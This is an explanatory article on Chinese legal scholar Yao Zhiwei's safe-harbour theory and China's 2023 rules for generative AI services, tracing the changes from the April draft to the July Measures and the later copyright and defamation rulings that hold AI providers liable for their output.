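# Yao Zhiwei on China's 2023 rules for generative AI services

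## Yao Zhiwei and the two versions of the rules

Yao Zhiwei (姚志伟) is a Chinese legal scholar who studies when online platforms must pay damages or face punishment for unlawful material that passes through their services. In 2023 he applied that work to generative AI, meaning software such as ChatGPT that produces text, images, audio or video on request. China was then writing its first rules for such services. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published a draft for comment on 11 April ("the draft"). On 13 July, it and six other state bodies published a heavily altered final text ("the Measures"). Both versions deal with questions Yao had already studied on ordinary platforms, above all who is responsible for unlawful content and how much checking the law can require of a company.

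### Career and writings

Yao is a professor of civil and commercial law at Guangdong University of Finance and Economics in Guangzhou. He moved there in 2019 from Guangdong University of Finance, a separate institution, according to *广东省高等教育“冲补强”提升计划期满考核重点学科建设简况表* (2025), his current university's self-assessment of its law discipline. The move explains why a 2018 article of his gives the older affiliation and his article on generative AI gives the newer one.

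In a separate report on its law degrees for 2023, Guangdong University of Finance and Economics names Yao as head of a research centre for AI law founded that year, which it describes as the first of its kind in Guangdong province. The 2025 self-assessment says the centre was approved in May 2025. The centre may have begun work before the university formally approved it, but neither document explains the difference in dates. Yao also teaches a graduate course on intellectual property, and the degree report lists him among staff who are vice-presidents or standing council members of national learned societies, in his case the civil law association of the China Law Society.

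Many of Yao's publications are about companies that stand between the state and a large number of users. *公法阴影下的避风港* ("A Safe Harbour in the Shadow of Public Law"), published in *Global Law Review* in 2018, is the most relevant to generative AI apart from the 2023 article itself. A safe harbour frees a company from liability for other people's unlawful content if it meets set conditions, and the article examines how duties owed to regulators can weaken that protection. In March 2023 Yao published an article on the "gatekeeper" duties of large platforms regarding personal information, which other authors had cited 62 times by August 2025, by the university's count. His book on e-commerce law followed in March 2024. The same month he wrote an advisory report on "self-media", the Chinese term for individuals and small outfits that publish through social media accounts, and the president of the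 China Law Society responded with a written instruction.

Yao wrote the article on generative AI with Li Zhuolin, a master's student at Yao's university who had enrolled in September 2022. *生成式人工智能内容风险的法律规制*, or "Legal Regulations on the Risks of Generative Artificial Intelligence Content" (Yao and Li, 2023), appeared in the *Journal of Xi'an Jiaotong University (Social Sciences)*, volume 43, number 5, pages 147 to 160, with support from a key project of the National Social Science Fund. Its keywords are generative AI, content risk, ChatGPT, information disclosure, content responsibility and safe harbour. The last three roughly match the legal questions involved: what a company must disclose, whether it is responsible for what its system generates, and on what conditions it might escape liability.

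It is unclear whether the article deals with the draft, the Measures or both. The journal's catalogue entry has no abstract, and neither the title nor the keywords mention the draft or the Measures. The publication date doesn't settle the question either. The journal comes out every two months, so a fifth issue falls around September, after the Measures took effect, but authors usually finish a manuscript months earlier. This uncertainty matters because a criticism of one version may not apply to the other.

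This journal article is Yao's only documented comment on generative AI. It is unclear whether he also spoke to newspapers, sent the regulator a submission during the consultation, or has returned to the subject since.

### The regulator and the rank of its rules

The Cyberspace Administration supervises online content, data protection and network security in China. It is both a state agency and the office of a Communist Party commission on internet policy, with one staff under two names. The State Council, China's cabinet, gave it authority over online content nationwide in 2014. Most of Chinese platforms' duties to the state over users' posts come from this agency or from statutes it enforces.

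The Measures are departmental rules, which ministries and agencies issue. They rank below the statutes of the National People's Congress and its Standing Committee, and below the administrative regulations of the State Council. A departmental rule binds the companies it covers, but it must be based on higher law and cannot amend it, so Article 1 names the statutes on which the Measures are based. The low rank matters for liability because the Cyberspace Administration cannot rewrite the Civil Code, under which a person defamed by AI output, for example, would sue. Its rules can still influence such a lawsuit indirectly if a judge treats a breach of them as evidence of fault, and Yao was worried about this in 2018.

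The process was quick. Zhong Lun's *要点解析丨《生成式人工智能服务管理办法(征求意见稿)》(双语)* (2023), a law firm's bilingual note on the draft, gives 10 May 2023 as the last day for comments, which left the public about a month. The later dates come from the order at the head of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), the official text of the Measures. The agency adopted the Measures at an internal meeting on 23 May, thirteen days after comments closed. The order is dated 10 July, and the Measures were published on 13 July and took effect on 15 August. The order doesn't date the six other bodies' consent, so it is unclear how much of the rewriting took place before the May meeting and how much in the seven weeks after it. The final title added the word "Interim", although the text has no expiry date.

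### Who counts as a provider

Nearly every duty in the two texts falls on the "provider". Article 22 of the Measures defines a provider as any organisation or individual that uses generative AI technology to offer generative AI services, including through a programming interface, which lets one company's software use another company's model. Article 5 of the draft similarly covered anyone who offered chat or the generation of text, images or sound, and anyone whose interface enabled others to generate such material. It also made the provider responsible as the producer of the content.

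The reference to interfaces widens the class of providers considerably. Suppose a small firm launches a homework helper for the public and runs it on a large developer's model. The small firm is a provider because it offers the service. The developer can be one too, because it supplies the capability through an interface. The definition applies regardless of a company's size and does not divide the duties between the two companies.

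A service must also be offered to the public in China for the rules to apply. Article 2 of the Measures covers the use of generative AI technology to offer "the public within the territory" services that generate text, images, audio, video and other content. Because coverage depends on where the audience is, the rules apply to a foreign company that opens its chatbot to people in China. Where the state has separate rules for news publishing, film production or artistic creation, those rules take priority.

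Article 2 then exempts industry bodies, companies, universities, research institutes, public cultural institutions and professional bodies that develop or apply the technology without offering it to the public in China. A laboratory that trains a model and publishes only a paper is exempt, as is a bank that gives its own staff a drafting assistant. The exemption ends for a given model on the day the organisation opens that model to the public. The Measures' requirements on training data also apply from that day, so a developer that plans a public launch has good reason to follow them from the start.

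### What changed between April and July

Two law-firm documents make the changes easy to trace: Han Kun Law Offices' *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》与征求意见稿对比* (2023), a marked-up text, and Cai (2023), in *新法速递*, a table of old and new articles. The general changes, leaving aside the rules on content and accuracy, are these:

| | Draft, April 2023 | Measures, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Issuing bodies | Cyberspace Administration alone | Cyberspace Administration and six others |
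| Activity covered | Developing or using generative AI products to serve the public in China | Using generative AI technology to serve the public in China |
| Research and internal use | No express exemption | Exempt if the public has no access |
| Parent statutes named | Cybersecurity Law, Data Security Law, Personal Information Protection Law | The same three and the Science and Technology Progress Law |
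| Heaviest sanctions of the text's own | Suspension or termination of the service, and a fine | Suspension of the service |

The change of scope was probably the one that helped developers most. The draft applied to those who "develop or use" generative AI products to serve the public, and a cautious lawyer could read "develop" as covering work done long before any launch. Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), in *平衡与发展*, an analysis from Han Kun, credit public comments for the new exemption. In their view, it greatly lightens the compliance burden at the research stage and relieves the many companies that wanted to connect to a generative AI service only to make their own staff more efficient.

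The six additional bodies are the National Development and Reform Commission, which is the state's economic planning agency; the ministries of education, of science and technology, of industry and information technology, and of public security; and the National Radio and Television Administration. Several of them have the job of promoting technology or industry, while the Cyberspace Administration mainly exercises control. The published record does not show who asked for which change, so it is unclear whether the economic ministries softened the text. The six also include the police ministry and the broadcasting regulator, neither of which is an obvious advocate of lighter rules.

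The final version gives innovation more space, but some summaries overstate the contrast, since the draft already contained an article promising state support for home-grown algorithms and frameworks. Article 3 of the Measures adds the governing principle that the state gives equal weight to development and security, and combines the promotion of innovation with governance by law. PwC's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023), a client briefing, also points to new provisions that encourage shared platforms, independent innovation, international exchange and use across many fields. A company could not enforce these provisions in court. They may still matter to an official deciding how strictly to apply a vague duty, particularly since the Measures commit regulators to an "inclusive and prudent" approach that varies with the type and level of risk.

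The revision that gave innovation its own principle also added security to the aims in Article 1. The draft's stated purpose was to promote the healthy development and regulated use of generative AI. The Measures keep that purpose and add two others: to safeguard national security and the public interest, and to protect the lawful rights of citizens and organisations.

Commentators nevertheless agree that the final rules are less restrictive than the draft. Cai finds the obligations more restrained. Kawashima (2025), a scholar at Kobe University, goes further in *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点*, calling the draft extremely control-heavy and the July text a sudden turn towards technological innovation. The law firms and PwC advise the companies that benefited, so their approval is unsurprising. Kawashima's agreement carries more weight because it comes from outside that business. Yao's own view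 of the general changes is not available.

Penalties changed less in substance than the deletions suggest. Under both texts, regulators first apply the penalties in existing statutes and administrative regulations. The texts' own sanctions apply only where those laws contain none, and begin with a warning, public criticism and an order to correct the breach by a deadline. If a provider refused to comply, or its breach was serious, the draft also provided for suspension or termination of the service and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, then roughly 1,450 to 14,500 US dollars. Article 21 of the Measures keeps suspension but drops termination and the fine. PwC reads this as a preference for guidance and correction before punishment.

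The fine removed in the revision was trivial for a large technology company, and the serious threat was the power to end a service permanently. Suspension is still a heavy sanction, because Article 21 sets no maximum length for it. Providers can also still face large fines, since Article 21 refers to the Personal Information Protection Law, under which a company can be fined up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of the previous year's turnover for a serious breach. These sanctions all belong to public law, which covers the duties that companies owe to the state and that regulators enforce. Neither version of the rules gives an injured person a right to damages, so anyone who wants compensation for what a system generated has to sue under the Civil Code.

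## Why a duty to review content can undermine a safe harbour

Chinese courts had handled such lawsuits for years before generative AI, because people also sue platforms over what users post. A platform's main defence is the safe harbour. In his 2018 article in *Global Law Review* (issue 1), Yao argues that a company's duty to the state to check users' posts can make it lose this defence when injured people sue under private law.

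### From American copyright law to Article 36

The model for the safe harbour is section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which the US Congress passed in 1998. Zhu Kaixin (2020) explains in *“避风港制度”该何去何从?* that Congress wanted to make online companies' liability predictable, so that they did not face incalculable damages for their users' infringements, and to protect copyright owners as online infringement became easy and common. Under the resulting rule, often called "notice and takedown", a network service provider (a company that hosts, carries or links to content made by others) typically avoids damages if it removes infringing material once the owner notifies it. Under section 512(m), it does not have to monitor its service or search for infringements to keep this protection. Yao treats that as an essential part of the safe harbour, since no company could check everything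 its users post.

China adopted the rule in stages. The Supreme People's Court first tried it for copyright disputes in 2000, and the State Council issued regulations in 2006. Article 36 of the Tort Liability Law of 2009 then extended it to other civil wrongs, such as defamation. A provider that receives a notice and does not act promptly shares liability for the additional harm. A provider that knows of an infringement and does nothing also shares liability, even if nobody sent a notice.

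The Civil Code of 2020 replaced the Tort Liability Law but kept this approach. In *Making the Private Public*, a summary of research on Chinese content moderation, Xiao (2023) reports that the legislature's legal staff still read the law as imposing no general duty to monitor. A claimant who never sent a notice therefore has to show that the company knew or should have known of the infringement.

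### A duty in public law and an exemption in private law

Yao defines a duty to review as an obligation to actively check whether other people's content is unlawful and to stop it promptly if it is. He means a general duty covering all content. Chinese law allows narrower duties to check particular material for a particular purpose.

A duty of care, the level of caution a company must show to avoid being at fault, is less demanding than a duty to review content. The company must act when it can or should recognise a violation, but it does not have to search for violations. Yao criticises other scholars for using the two terms interchangeably. If they meant the same thing, a statute that freed platforms from reviewing content would also free them from taking any care, which no legislature intended.

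Private law in China clearly excludes the general duty to review. Under a Supreme People's Court interpretation on online copyright, judges may not find a provider at fault merely because it did not actively review what users posted. In a 2011 policy document, the same court told judges not to impose a general duty of prior review or a relatively high duty of care.

However, public law requires platforms to review content, which private law excuses them from doing. Yao notes that rules on online food sales require platforms to check the food businesses they host and the information those businesses post, and that rules on online trading require a system of inspection and monitoring. Article 47 of the Cybersecurity Law is vaguer and only requires network operators to strengthen their "management" of users' information. The Cyberspace Administration evidently takes that to include review, because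 its rules for online forums, issued under the same law, require a system for reviewing information and staff to run it.

Yao calls this situation a "paradoxical parallel" (悖论式并行). A regulator can fine a platform for failing to screen posts while a court refuses to award damages for the same failure, so the two bodies of law do not strictly contradict each other. They conflict when a judge in a civil case relies on the regulatory duty.

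### How the public duty reaches civil cases

In the simplest form of the problem, a court reasons that because a company must review content for the state, it owes the same review to private persons. Yao's example began in 2004, when a user of a Sohu message board posted an article accusing the company Lantian Technology of being a gang of swindlers. Lantian sued Sohu, a large web portal, but could not prove that it had sent Sohu a notice. The case therefore depended on whether Sohu should have checked the post without being asked.

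The Suzhou Intermediate People's Court held that it should have. Regulations on internet information services banned nine categories of content, and the court said Sohu had to check posts for such content, by hand or by technical means, even without a complaint. It called this a duty of prudent care. Yao objects that the court was imposing a duty to review, taken from public law. The court distinguished this duty from the one that applies in copyright disputes, so the threat to the copyright safe harbour is Yao's extrapolation. He thinks other courts could easily apply the same reasoning to other kinds of infringement.

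A court can also treat a breach of the public duty as proof of carelessness. In 2008 the Guangzhou Intermediate People's Court held Guxiang, Google's operating company in China, liable in a trademark case brought by a company named Gangyi over keyword promotion in search results. The court classified the promotion as advertising and based liability on Guxiang's failure to verify the content, which Article 27 of the Advertising Law then in force required advertising businesses to do. The court did not explain how a duty to verify advertisements related to trademarks. Yao reconstructs the reasoning as being that Guxiang had failed to take reasonable care because it broke a regulatory rule, and was therefore at fault.

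The remaining problem is that obeying the regulator can lead courts to expect more caution from a company. They normally expect little from a platform that has no real contact with the content it carries, and more from one that selects, edits or recommends it. A company that reviews uploads also has contact with them. In a case against the video site Tudou, the Shanghai High People's Court noted that the site's staff screened uploads, mainly for politically hostile, pornographic and violent material. The court thought the reviewers must have noticed that an upload of *Crazy Stone*, a popular film at the time, was an infringement, so Tudou should have known. Yet broadcasting rules required Tudou to employ those reviewers, and it risked administrative or even criminal penalties if it did not.

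Yao doesn't estimate how often courts reason in these ways, and all three disputes began before Article 36 existed. But the pattern continued. Xiao cites the Sohu and Guxiang judgments as examples of courts turning a monitoring duty into a duty of care. Xiao also cites rulings from two Beijing courts, in cases filed in 2019 and 2021, in which platforms risked losing the safe harbour because they had acted against harmful content on their own initiative.

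### The firewall and the exemption

Yao's first remedy is a "firewall" between the public and private duties. Yao argues that judges should recognise the difference, stop deriving one duty from the other, and use a test to decide which regulatory breaches may count as fault.

Chinese contract law already had such a filter when Yao wrote. A contract was void if it broke a mandatory provision of a statute or an administrative regulation, but lesser public rules did not have that effect. Tort law had no equivalent, and Yao thinks this allowed any public rule to enter a civil case unchecked. He takes his test from Article 184 of Taiwan's civil code, under which a person who breaks a law that protects others must compensate them for the resulting harm, unless that person can prove there was no negligence. A law qualifies as a "protective norm" only if it meets three conditions:

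- It describes a duty of conduct clearly enough.
- The injured person belongs to the group it is meant to protect.
- The harm is to an interest it is meant to protect.

The test gives a different result in the Guxiang case. Article 27 set out a specific duty, but its purpose was to protect consumers by preventing false advertising, and Gangyi was complaining of harm to its trademark. On Yao's reading, the breach might have justified a penalty from the advertising regulator but did not show fault towards Gangyi. He suggests that the Supreme People's Court introduce the test for online cases through a judicial interpretation, and that judges use their discretion to apply it until then.

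The second remedy is to exempt companies that carry out their public duty to review content. A court could not treat the review itself as the kind of contact with content that raises the duty of care, and so could not infer from the review that the company should have known of an infringement. Yao relies on American precedent. A House of Representatives report on the 1998 Act said that courts should not deny a company the safe harbour for monitoring for infringement, and a federal court took a similar view in *Hendrickson v. eBay* in 2001. Those sources concern voluntary monitoring. A company that the state compels to review content has an even better claim to protection, because it cannot avoid the risk by stopping its reviews.

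Suppose a video site screens every upload for pornography and violence, as its regulator requires. A user uploads a well-known film. The reviewer finds neither and approves it, and the film's owner sues for damages without first sending a notice. The site would probably win under the safe harbour alone, because it had no notice and no duty to search for infringements, but it would probably lose under the Tudou reasoning, because an employee had watched a famous film and should have realised that the uploader had no right to it. The site would be no safer if it stopped screening, because the regulator could punish it and the owner could present the missing review as proof of fault, as in the Guxiang case.

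Under Yao's exemption, the owner could not use the screening against the site. The firewall would also prevent the owner from using a failure to screen, as long as the rule the site broke was not meant to protect copyright. The owner could still send a notice, and the site would then have to remove the film or share liability. But the owner would lose compensation for the period before the notice.

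As Yao words it, the exemption prevents a finding that the company "should have known", so a site whose reviewer actually recognised the infringement would presumably remain liable. That distinction is hard to apply when a court says, as in Tudou, that the reviewers could not have failed to notice. European law has the same difficulty. Xiao (2025), in *Reforming Intermediary Copyright Liability in China*, notes that under Article 7 of the EU's Digital Services Act a company does not lose its immunity solely because it looks for illegal content in good faith or takes steps that EU law requires. But it can still lose the immunity if what it finds gives it actual knowledge. Yao also notes that a platform may be liable for wrongly blocking lawful content, but his proposed clause does not cover that.

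### When a regulatory breach is evidence of fault

Yao accepts that breach of a regulatory duty counts as evidence of fault when the rule is a protective norm. He argues against the broader view, which he quotes from the civil law scholar Qu Maohui, that any law in force can create a duty of care, whether or not it is a civil law. Qu's position has a practical advantage because regulatory duties are often specific. Companies can learn in advance what the law requires, and courts do not have to invent a standard after the harm.

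A related objection concerns how courts decide that a company "should have known". Feng Shujie, in *论网络服务提供者间接侵权责任的过错形态*, a study of platforms' fault in infringement cases, reports another researcher's argument that this is not a purely factual question. A court must first decide what the platform had to check, and a platform that did not check it is at fault. The argument concerns review for intellectual property infringements and is not a reply to Yao. But if judges need a standard for what a platform ought to have looked for, they will be tempted to take it from the regulator. Yao could answer that a court cannot infer from a duty to look for pornography how carefully a site should look for pirated films.

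That answer works well for copyright and trademarks but less well for defamation. The nine banned categories in the Sohu case include content that insults or defames others or infringes their lawful rights. A defamed company could plausibly argue that this rule exists to protect its reputation. Yao tests only the Guxiang case against his conditions, and the Sohu judgment might meet them, at least if the duty is clear enough. The broadcasting rules that applied to Tudou contain similar words about "lawful rights", which a copyright owner might also try to use. How well that answer holds would therefore depend heavily on how narrowly courts read such phrases.

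### Technical review

Under either remedy, the platform still has to screen content, and regulators can still punish it for what it misses. In *网络安全行政处罚的归责原则* (2018), a study of penalties under the Cybersecurity Law, Yin Peipei argues that the statute requires a company to act only on illegal information it has discovered, so a penalty should depend on fault. Yin finds that in practice agencies have not taken fault into account. In *避風港原則的刑法教義學理論建構*, Wang Huawei proposes limiting the state's power in criminal cases by carrying the civil safe harbour over into criminal law. This differs from Yao's firewall, which keeps public duties out of private law.

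Yao addressed the public duty in a 2019 follow-up article, whose title presents "technical review" (技术性审查) as the solution to the dilemma. He had sketched the idea at the end of the 2018 article. The European Commission had proposed in 2016 that certain platforms use content-recognition technology against piracy, and some Chinese scholars wanted a similar filtering duty. If private law came to require such filtering, Yao wrote, companies could also perform their public duty by technical means, and public and private law would again be consistent.

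The fullest available account of the 2019 article comes from Kong Xiangwen (2020), in *网络平台信息内容规制结构的公法反思*, an analysis of how the state regulates speech through platforms. Kong cites Yao for the point that regulators tend to judge by results, holding a platform responsible for illegal content whether or not it was at fault, which amounts to strict liability. Kong then adopts technical review as a compromise. The state would not require staff to check every post before publication, but a platform would have to run a screening system suited to its technology. A platform that did so would have met its duty even if some illegal content got through. Smaller platforms could buy the service from others. Kong does not say how many of these details come from Yao.

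Kong would limit this duty to content that harms the public interest. For content that harms only private interests, such as a pirated film, a platform would act on a notice or an official order but have no general duty to screen. Yao's 2018 sketch was more open to filtering in private law, and that part remains contested. Chen Jinchuan (2024), in *对网络服务提供者版权过滤义务的审视*, argues that current Chinese rules still exclude active monitoring for copyright and that compulsory filtering would upset the balance of notice and takedown. Filters also need a database of protected works and cannot make legal judgments.

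Screening for the state has the same weakness. Kong recounts that the microblog Weibo deleted a typhoon warning from China's Central Meteorological Observatory because it was a "yellow" alert, and "yellow" is also Chinese slang for pornography. A test based on conduct would protect a platform that ran a reasonable filter, but it would not help the user whose lawful post the filter deleted, so Kong wants the law to pair any duty to review with procedural protections for users.

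## Who answers for what an AI system generates

A safe harbour is meant for a company that carries content made by someone else. On Sohu's message board a user wrote the post, and on Tudou a user uploaded the film. A chatbot's user supplies only a prompt, perhaps a few neutral words, and the provider's model composes the answer. The provider isn't an ordinary publisher either, because its staff didn't write or choose the sentences and may never see them. Chinese internet law separates those who make content from those who carry it, and a chatbot provider has features of both.

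### Producer responsibility in the two texts

The draft put providers in the first category. Article 5 made them responsible as producers for whatever their products generated, without qualification. In the earlier example of a homework helper that runs on another company's model, both companies would have answered as producers for the same unlawful output.

Article 9 of the Measures keeps the principle but requires providers to bear a content producer's responsibility "according to law". In *生成式人工智能平台的著作权侵权责任* (2025), an article on AI platforms and copyright, law professor Xiong Qi of Huazhong University of Science and Technology traces the term "content producer" to Article 41 of China's 2020 rules on online content. Those rules define a producer as anyone who makes, copies or publishes such content. Article 9 therefore refers to duties that already exist elsewhere, whereas a reader could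 take Article 5 of the draft as creating a new liability for every output.

Article 9 also requires providers to sign service agreements with registered users that set out the rights and duties of both sides. An agreement might let a provider recover its losses from a user who deliberately provoked an unlawful answer, but it cannot bind a defamed person who never signed it.

Providers' duties after bad output is discovered changed more. Article 15 of the draft required providers to filter any output that broke the rules, whether they found it themselves or a user reported it. They also had three months to prevent the model from generating it again, by retraining or similar means. That is hard to guarantee, since a model can repeat a falsehood when someone words the question differently.

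Article 14 of the Measures requires a provider that discovers unlawful content to promptly stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the problem through measures such as further training, and report to the authorities. This duty covers only unlawful content, not all output that fails to meet the rules' requirements. The article sets no deadline for retraining and does not require the provider to guarantee the result. If users exploit the service for illegal activity, the provider must warn them, restrict their access or cut them off, and must keep records and report the activity to the authorities.

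Article 14 somewhat resembles notice and takedown in that the duty begins with discovery, but the provider owes that duty to the state, and compliance brings no immunity from lawsuits. The reporting duty could even help a claimant, because a report is a record that the provider knew about the output.

### Yao on AI providers

The keywords of Yao and Li's 2023 article suggest that they connected content responsibility with a safe harbour. The catalogue record does not show who would qualify for protection, on what conditions or against which claims, or whether Yao and Li endorsed or criticised the producer rule in either version.

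The evidence of Yao's later view is firmer. His 2025 article in *Global Law Review* (issue 6) concerns exemption from infringement liability for providers of AI search services. Cheng Xiao (2026), a law professor at Tsinghua University, summarises part of its argument in *论生成式人工智能侵害名誉权的侵权责任*, a study of AI and defamation.

Yao distinguishes conventional search, which returns links, from AI search, which answers the question directly. Even when part of the answer comes from a website, the model generates the words the user reads, so the provider has edited and processed the material. Yao concludes that the law therefore cannot classify the provider as a mere technical intermediary for the purposes of the safe harbour. Since the article's title refers to a system of exemption, he presumably wants some other protection to replace the safe harbour.

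Other scholars have proposed possible conditions for such a protection, but these are not evidence of Yao's own. Huang Yuye and Yang Yinan (2024), in *论生成式人工智能版权侵权“双阶”避风港规则的构建*, propose a copyright safe harbour with separate conditions for training and output. At the output stage, a provider would have to handle complaints, remove duplicate works from its data, reduce the model's tendency to memorise, resist malicious prompting and filter works on request. Wang Chongmin and Gu Jiayuan (2026), in *生成式人工智能服务提供者避风港规则的类型化重构*, would vary the conditions with the type of output. They would set stricter conditions where the model barely alters the user's input, because they consider the risk of infringement higher there.

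If, as Yao argued in 2018, a duty owed to regulators does not by itself create a duty to private persons, a court cannot award damages merely because Article 9, part of a departmental rule, calls the provider a content producer. Xiong makes this argument for copyright and cites Yao's 2018 article on the wider problem of public law encroaching on private law.

### Service provider or speaker

Xiong considers an AI platform to still be a network service provider in copyright disputes. The statutes behind the Measures belong to public law, so a court must classify the platform by what it does. Xiong argues that the platform does not store the infringing picture on its servers in advance or push it to anyone. It also cannot determine which elements will appear, since the same prompt may produce different pictures, and the user then shows the picture to the public. On this view, the platform is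 not a direct infringer because it has not itself supplied a work to the public.

Xiong would adapt the existing rules for storage and search services. A platform that merely responded to prompts would not have to screen them in advance, but one that steered users towards infringing prompts would be treated as if it should have known about the infringement. Once a particular prompt reliably reproduced an infringing work, the platform might have to change the model's parameters. After receiving a valid notice, it would also have to label the parts of its output that involved other people's works.

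Cheng, writing about reputation, reaches the opposite conclusion. An AI system has no legal personality and no property to pay with, so the law must attribute its output to someone. The provider influences that output by selecting and annotating training data, designing algorithms and setting training goals. Chinese rules, including Articles 4, 7, 8 and 14 of the Measures, already require the provider to prevent false or harmful content. Cheng therefore treats the output as the provider's own act. The notice and knowledge rules, which protect companies that carry other people's content, do not protect the provider here. Liability still depends on fault, and Cheng accepts that users, third parties and the limits of the technology may contribute to the harm.

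Cheng's argument from control is weaker than it appears, because the provider controls a model's tendencies but not its individual sentences. Xu Wei (2025), in *论生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权损害赔偿*, a study of damages, notes that a provider can foresee infringing output in general but not whether a specific item will appear. That is a good reason to say the provider did not intend the harm, but it does not make the user the author of the falsehood.

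Much of the disagreement comes from the scholars having different cases in mind. Someone who asks an image generator for a famous cartoon character wants that character, so Xiong can plausibly say that both the intention and the result come from the user. That reasoning doesn't transfer well to someone who asks about a lawyer's career and receives an answer containing a false criminal record, which they didn't request. Cheng seems right about that case, at least on whose act the answer is.

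Fault is harder to settle. Cheng would first treat any breach of a legal duty by the provider as negligence. A court would weigh the circumstances and the technology available at the time only if the provider had no such duty or had complied with it. This approach brings regulatory rules into civil cases more readily than Yao's protective-norm test. Xu also refers to protective norms, citing the Measures' requirements for lawful training data and clear annotation rules as examples. It is far from obvious that the annotation requirement exists to protect any particular person from defamation.

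Some proposals avoid choosing between the two categories. Xu Wei (2024), in *论通知规则在生成式人工智能侵权中的适用*, argues that the notice rule is a ground for imposing liability, not an exemption, so it can apply directly to AI providers. A complainant could identify the output with screenshots or a record of the conversation, and the provider would then have to try to prevent the output from recurring for a limited period. Yang Xianbin (2024), in *生成式人工智能服务提供者间接侵权责任的承担与限制*, regards the provider as both content producer and platform manager. A provider that neglected its duties would normally bear only supplementary liability, behind the direct wrongdoer, but would share full liability if it knew or should have known of the infringement.

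### The copyright rulings

The Guangzhou Internet Court ruled on this question on 8 February 2024, in case (2024) Yue 0192 Min Chu 113. The defendant ran a platform that offered AI chat and image generation. The platform could produce pictures of the Japanese superhero Ultraman when a user included the word "Ultraman" in a prompt, according to Ma, Xu and Wu (2026) in the practitioners' guide *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*. The court held that the platform infringed the claimant's rights.

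Xiong reports that the court criticised the platform for having no complaints mechanism, no warning about risks and no conspicuous labels on its output. The platform had also failed to take the technical steps the court expected, such as keyword filtering, to prevent pictures substantially similar to the original. Xu puts the award at only 10,000 yuan, including the claimant's reasonable costs.

The three safeguards that the court found missing came from the Measures, which were then less than six months old. As in the Guxiang case, a breach of regulatory rules helped to show fault towards a private claimant. Yao's 2018 test would probably treat the three requirements differently. The rule requiring a complaints mechanism might qualify as a protective norm, because the mechanism gives a copyright owner a way to stop an infringement. The labelling rule is less likely to qualify, because telling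 viewers that a picture is artificial does little for the owner of the character.

The ruling's result may not depend on the Measures. Wu Nan (2025), in *生成AIによる著作権侵害の一考察*, uses the ruling to argue that a provider can reasonably be held liable for neglecting its duty of care even in Japan, which has no equivalent rules.

The Hangzhou Internet Court took a different approach in a similar dispute, case (2024) Zhe 0192 Min Chu 1587. According to Xiong, it held that a platform has no automatic duty to review prompts in advance or to check how users spread the results. The platform could be liable only for contributing to a user's infringement, and only if it was at fault regarding that specific infringement. The platform still lost because it had not taken the necessary measures, and the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court fully endorsed the decision.

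Both claimants won, but the approach a court takes affects what later claimants must prove. Covington (2026), an American law firm, also finds two approaches in the Chinese cases. Under one, the provider is liable regardless of what caused the infringing output or whether the provider could control it. Chinese courts do not have to follow either approach, because earlier judgments are informative but not binding. The principles in Chambers' *Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), another practitioners' guide, are closer to the Hangzhou ruling. Under these principles, a platform has no general duty to review prompts or training data, and it is liable for contributing to infringement only if it knew or should have known about the infringement and failed to act. A commercial platform may face a higher duty of care.

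### A false conviction in a search answer

In September 2024 a Nanjing lawyer surnamed Li searched for his name, profession and city on the Chinese search engine Baidu. Its "AI smart answer" falsely stated, beside a photograph of Li in his lawyer's robe, that he had been sentenced to three years in prison for causing an explosion. *People's Court Daily* (2026) recounts the resulting lawsuit in *“AI幻觉”编造罪名，平台被判担责* without naming Baidu. *Legal Daily* (2026) names the company in *舆论关注“人工智能大模型名誉侵权第一案”*.

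Li sent a lawyer's letter and an email complaint, but Baidu did not act on them, according to the court newspaper. He then sued for deletion, a public apology and more than 450,000 yuan. Baidu replied that the answer was a hallucination, a plausible but false output from a model, and that the company could not have foreseen the harm.

Under the producer rule alone, Baidu would answer to the regulator as though it had written the sentence. The draft would have given it three months to stop the model from repeating the claim. Article 14 of the Measures would require it to remove the answer promptly once discovered, correct the problem and report it, but Li would receive no money under either text.

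The record of Yao and Li Zhuolin's article does not give the conditions of their safe harbour, so it is unclear how Li would fare under it. Under the ordinary notice rule, by comparison, Baidu would have a defence for the period before the letter, unless it already knew or should have known of the falsehood. It would lose that defence by failing to act after receiving the letter, and would then be liable for the additional harm. Yao's 2018 exemption might help Baidu with the earlier period, by preventing a court from inferring knowledge from screening that the state required. But under his 2025 argument about AI search, which closely fits this product, Baidu would not be an intermediary.

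The courts applied fault liability. The Nanjing Jiangbei New Area People's Court held that Baidu had combined the text and photograph and displayed them in a public online space, which inevitably lowered Li's standing. According to the newspaper's account of the reasoning, the service had moved from "information integration" to "content output", and a provider that actively processes and publishes information has a higher duty to review it and control the risks. Baidu had deleted the answer by the time of the hearing. The court ordered Baidu to apologize in writing but awarded no damages, because Li had not proved his losses. The Nanjing Intermediate People's Court dismissed Baidu's appeal in 2026.

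It was Xu Minchuan, a Southeast University academic quoted in *Legal Daily*, not the court, who said that the safe harbour could not protect Baidu. Xu reads the fault standard as requiring a level of care that matches the provider's technical control. In Xu's view, a company that offers answers to the public should foresee the danger of subjects such as criminal records and have filters, fact-checking and quick correction in place. MLex's *Nanjing appeal court holds China AI provider liable for hallucinated defamation* (2026), a legal news report, likewise finds that the ruling does not impose strict liability.

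The outcome of Yao's protective-norm test is less certain here than in the copyright cases. Article 4 of the Measures, which the court newspaper cites in explaining the judgment, expressly forbids infringing others' right to reputation. Li belongs to the group it protects and suffered the harm it addresses. But the test also requires a clear duty of conduct, and Article 4 prohibits a result without specifying the precautions a provider must take, so a court could reasonably decide either way.

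Cheng argues that a chatbot's false answer about a person is not publication if only that person sees it, because it cannot lower anyone else's opinion of them. Someone who found the falsehood by asking a chatbot about himself would therefore need evidence that another person had seen it too. Xu Wei would make the claim easier by treating the false output as preliminary evidence of harm and requiring the provider to disprove it. A prominent warning that answers may be wrong would help the provider, since readers would have less reason to believe the answers. Cheng describes an American case, *Walters v. OpenAI*, in which a Georgia state court rejected a radio host's claim over a false embezzlement story from ChatGPT. The court held that a reader could not reasonably take the statement as fact and that the host had not proved fault.

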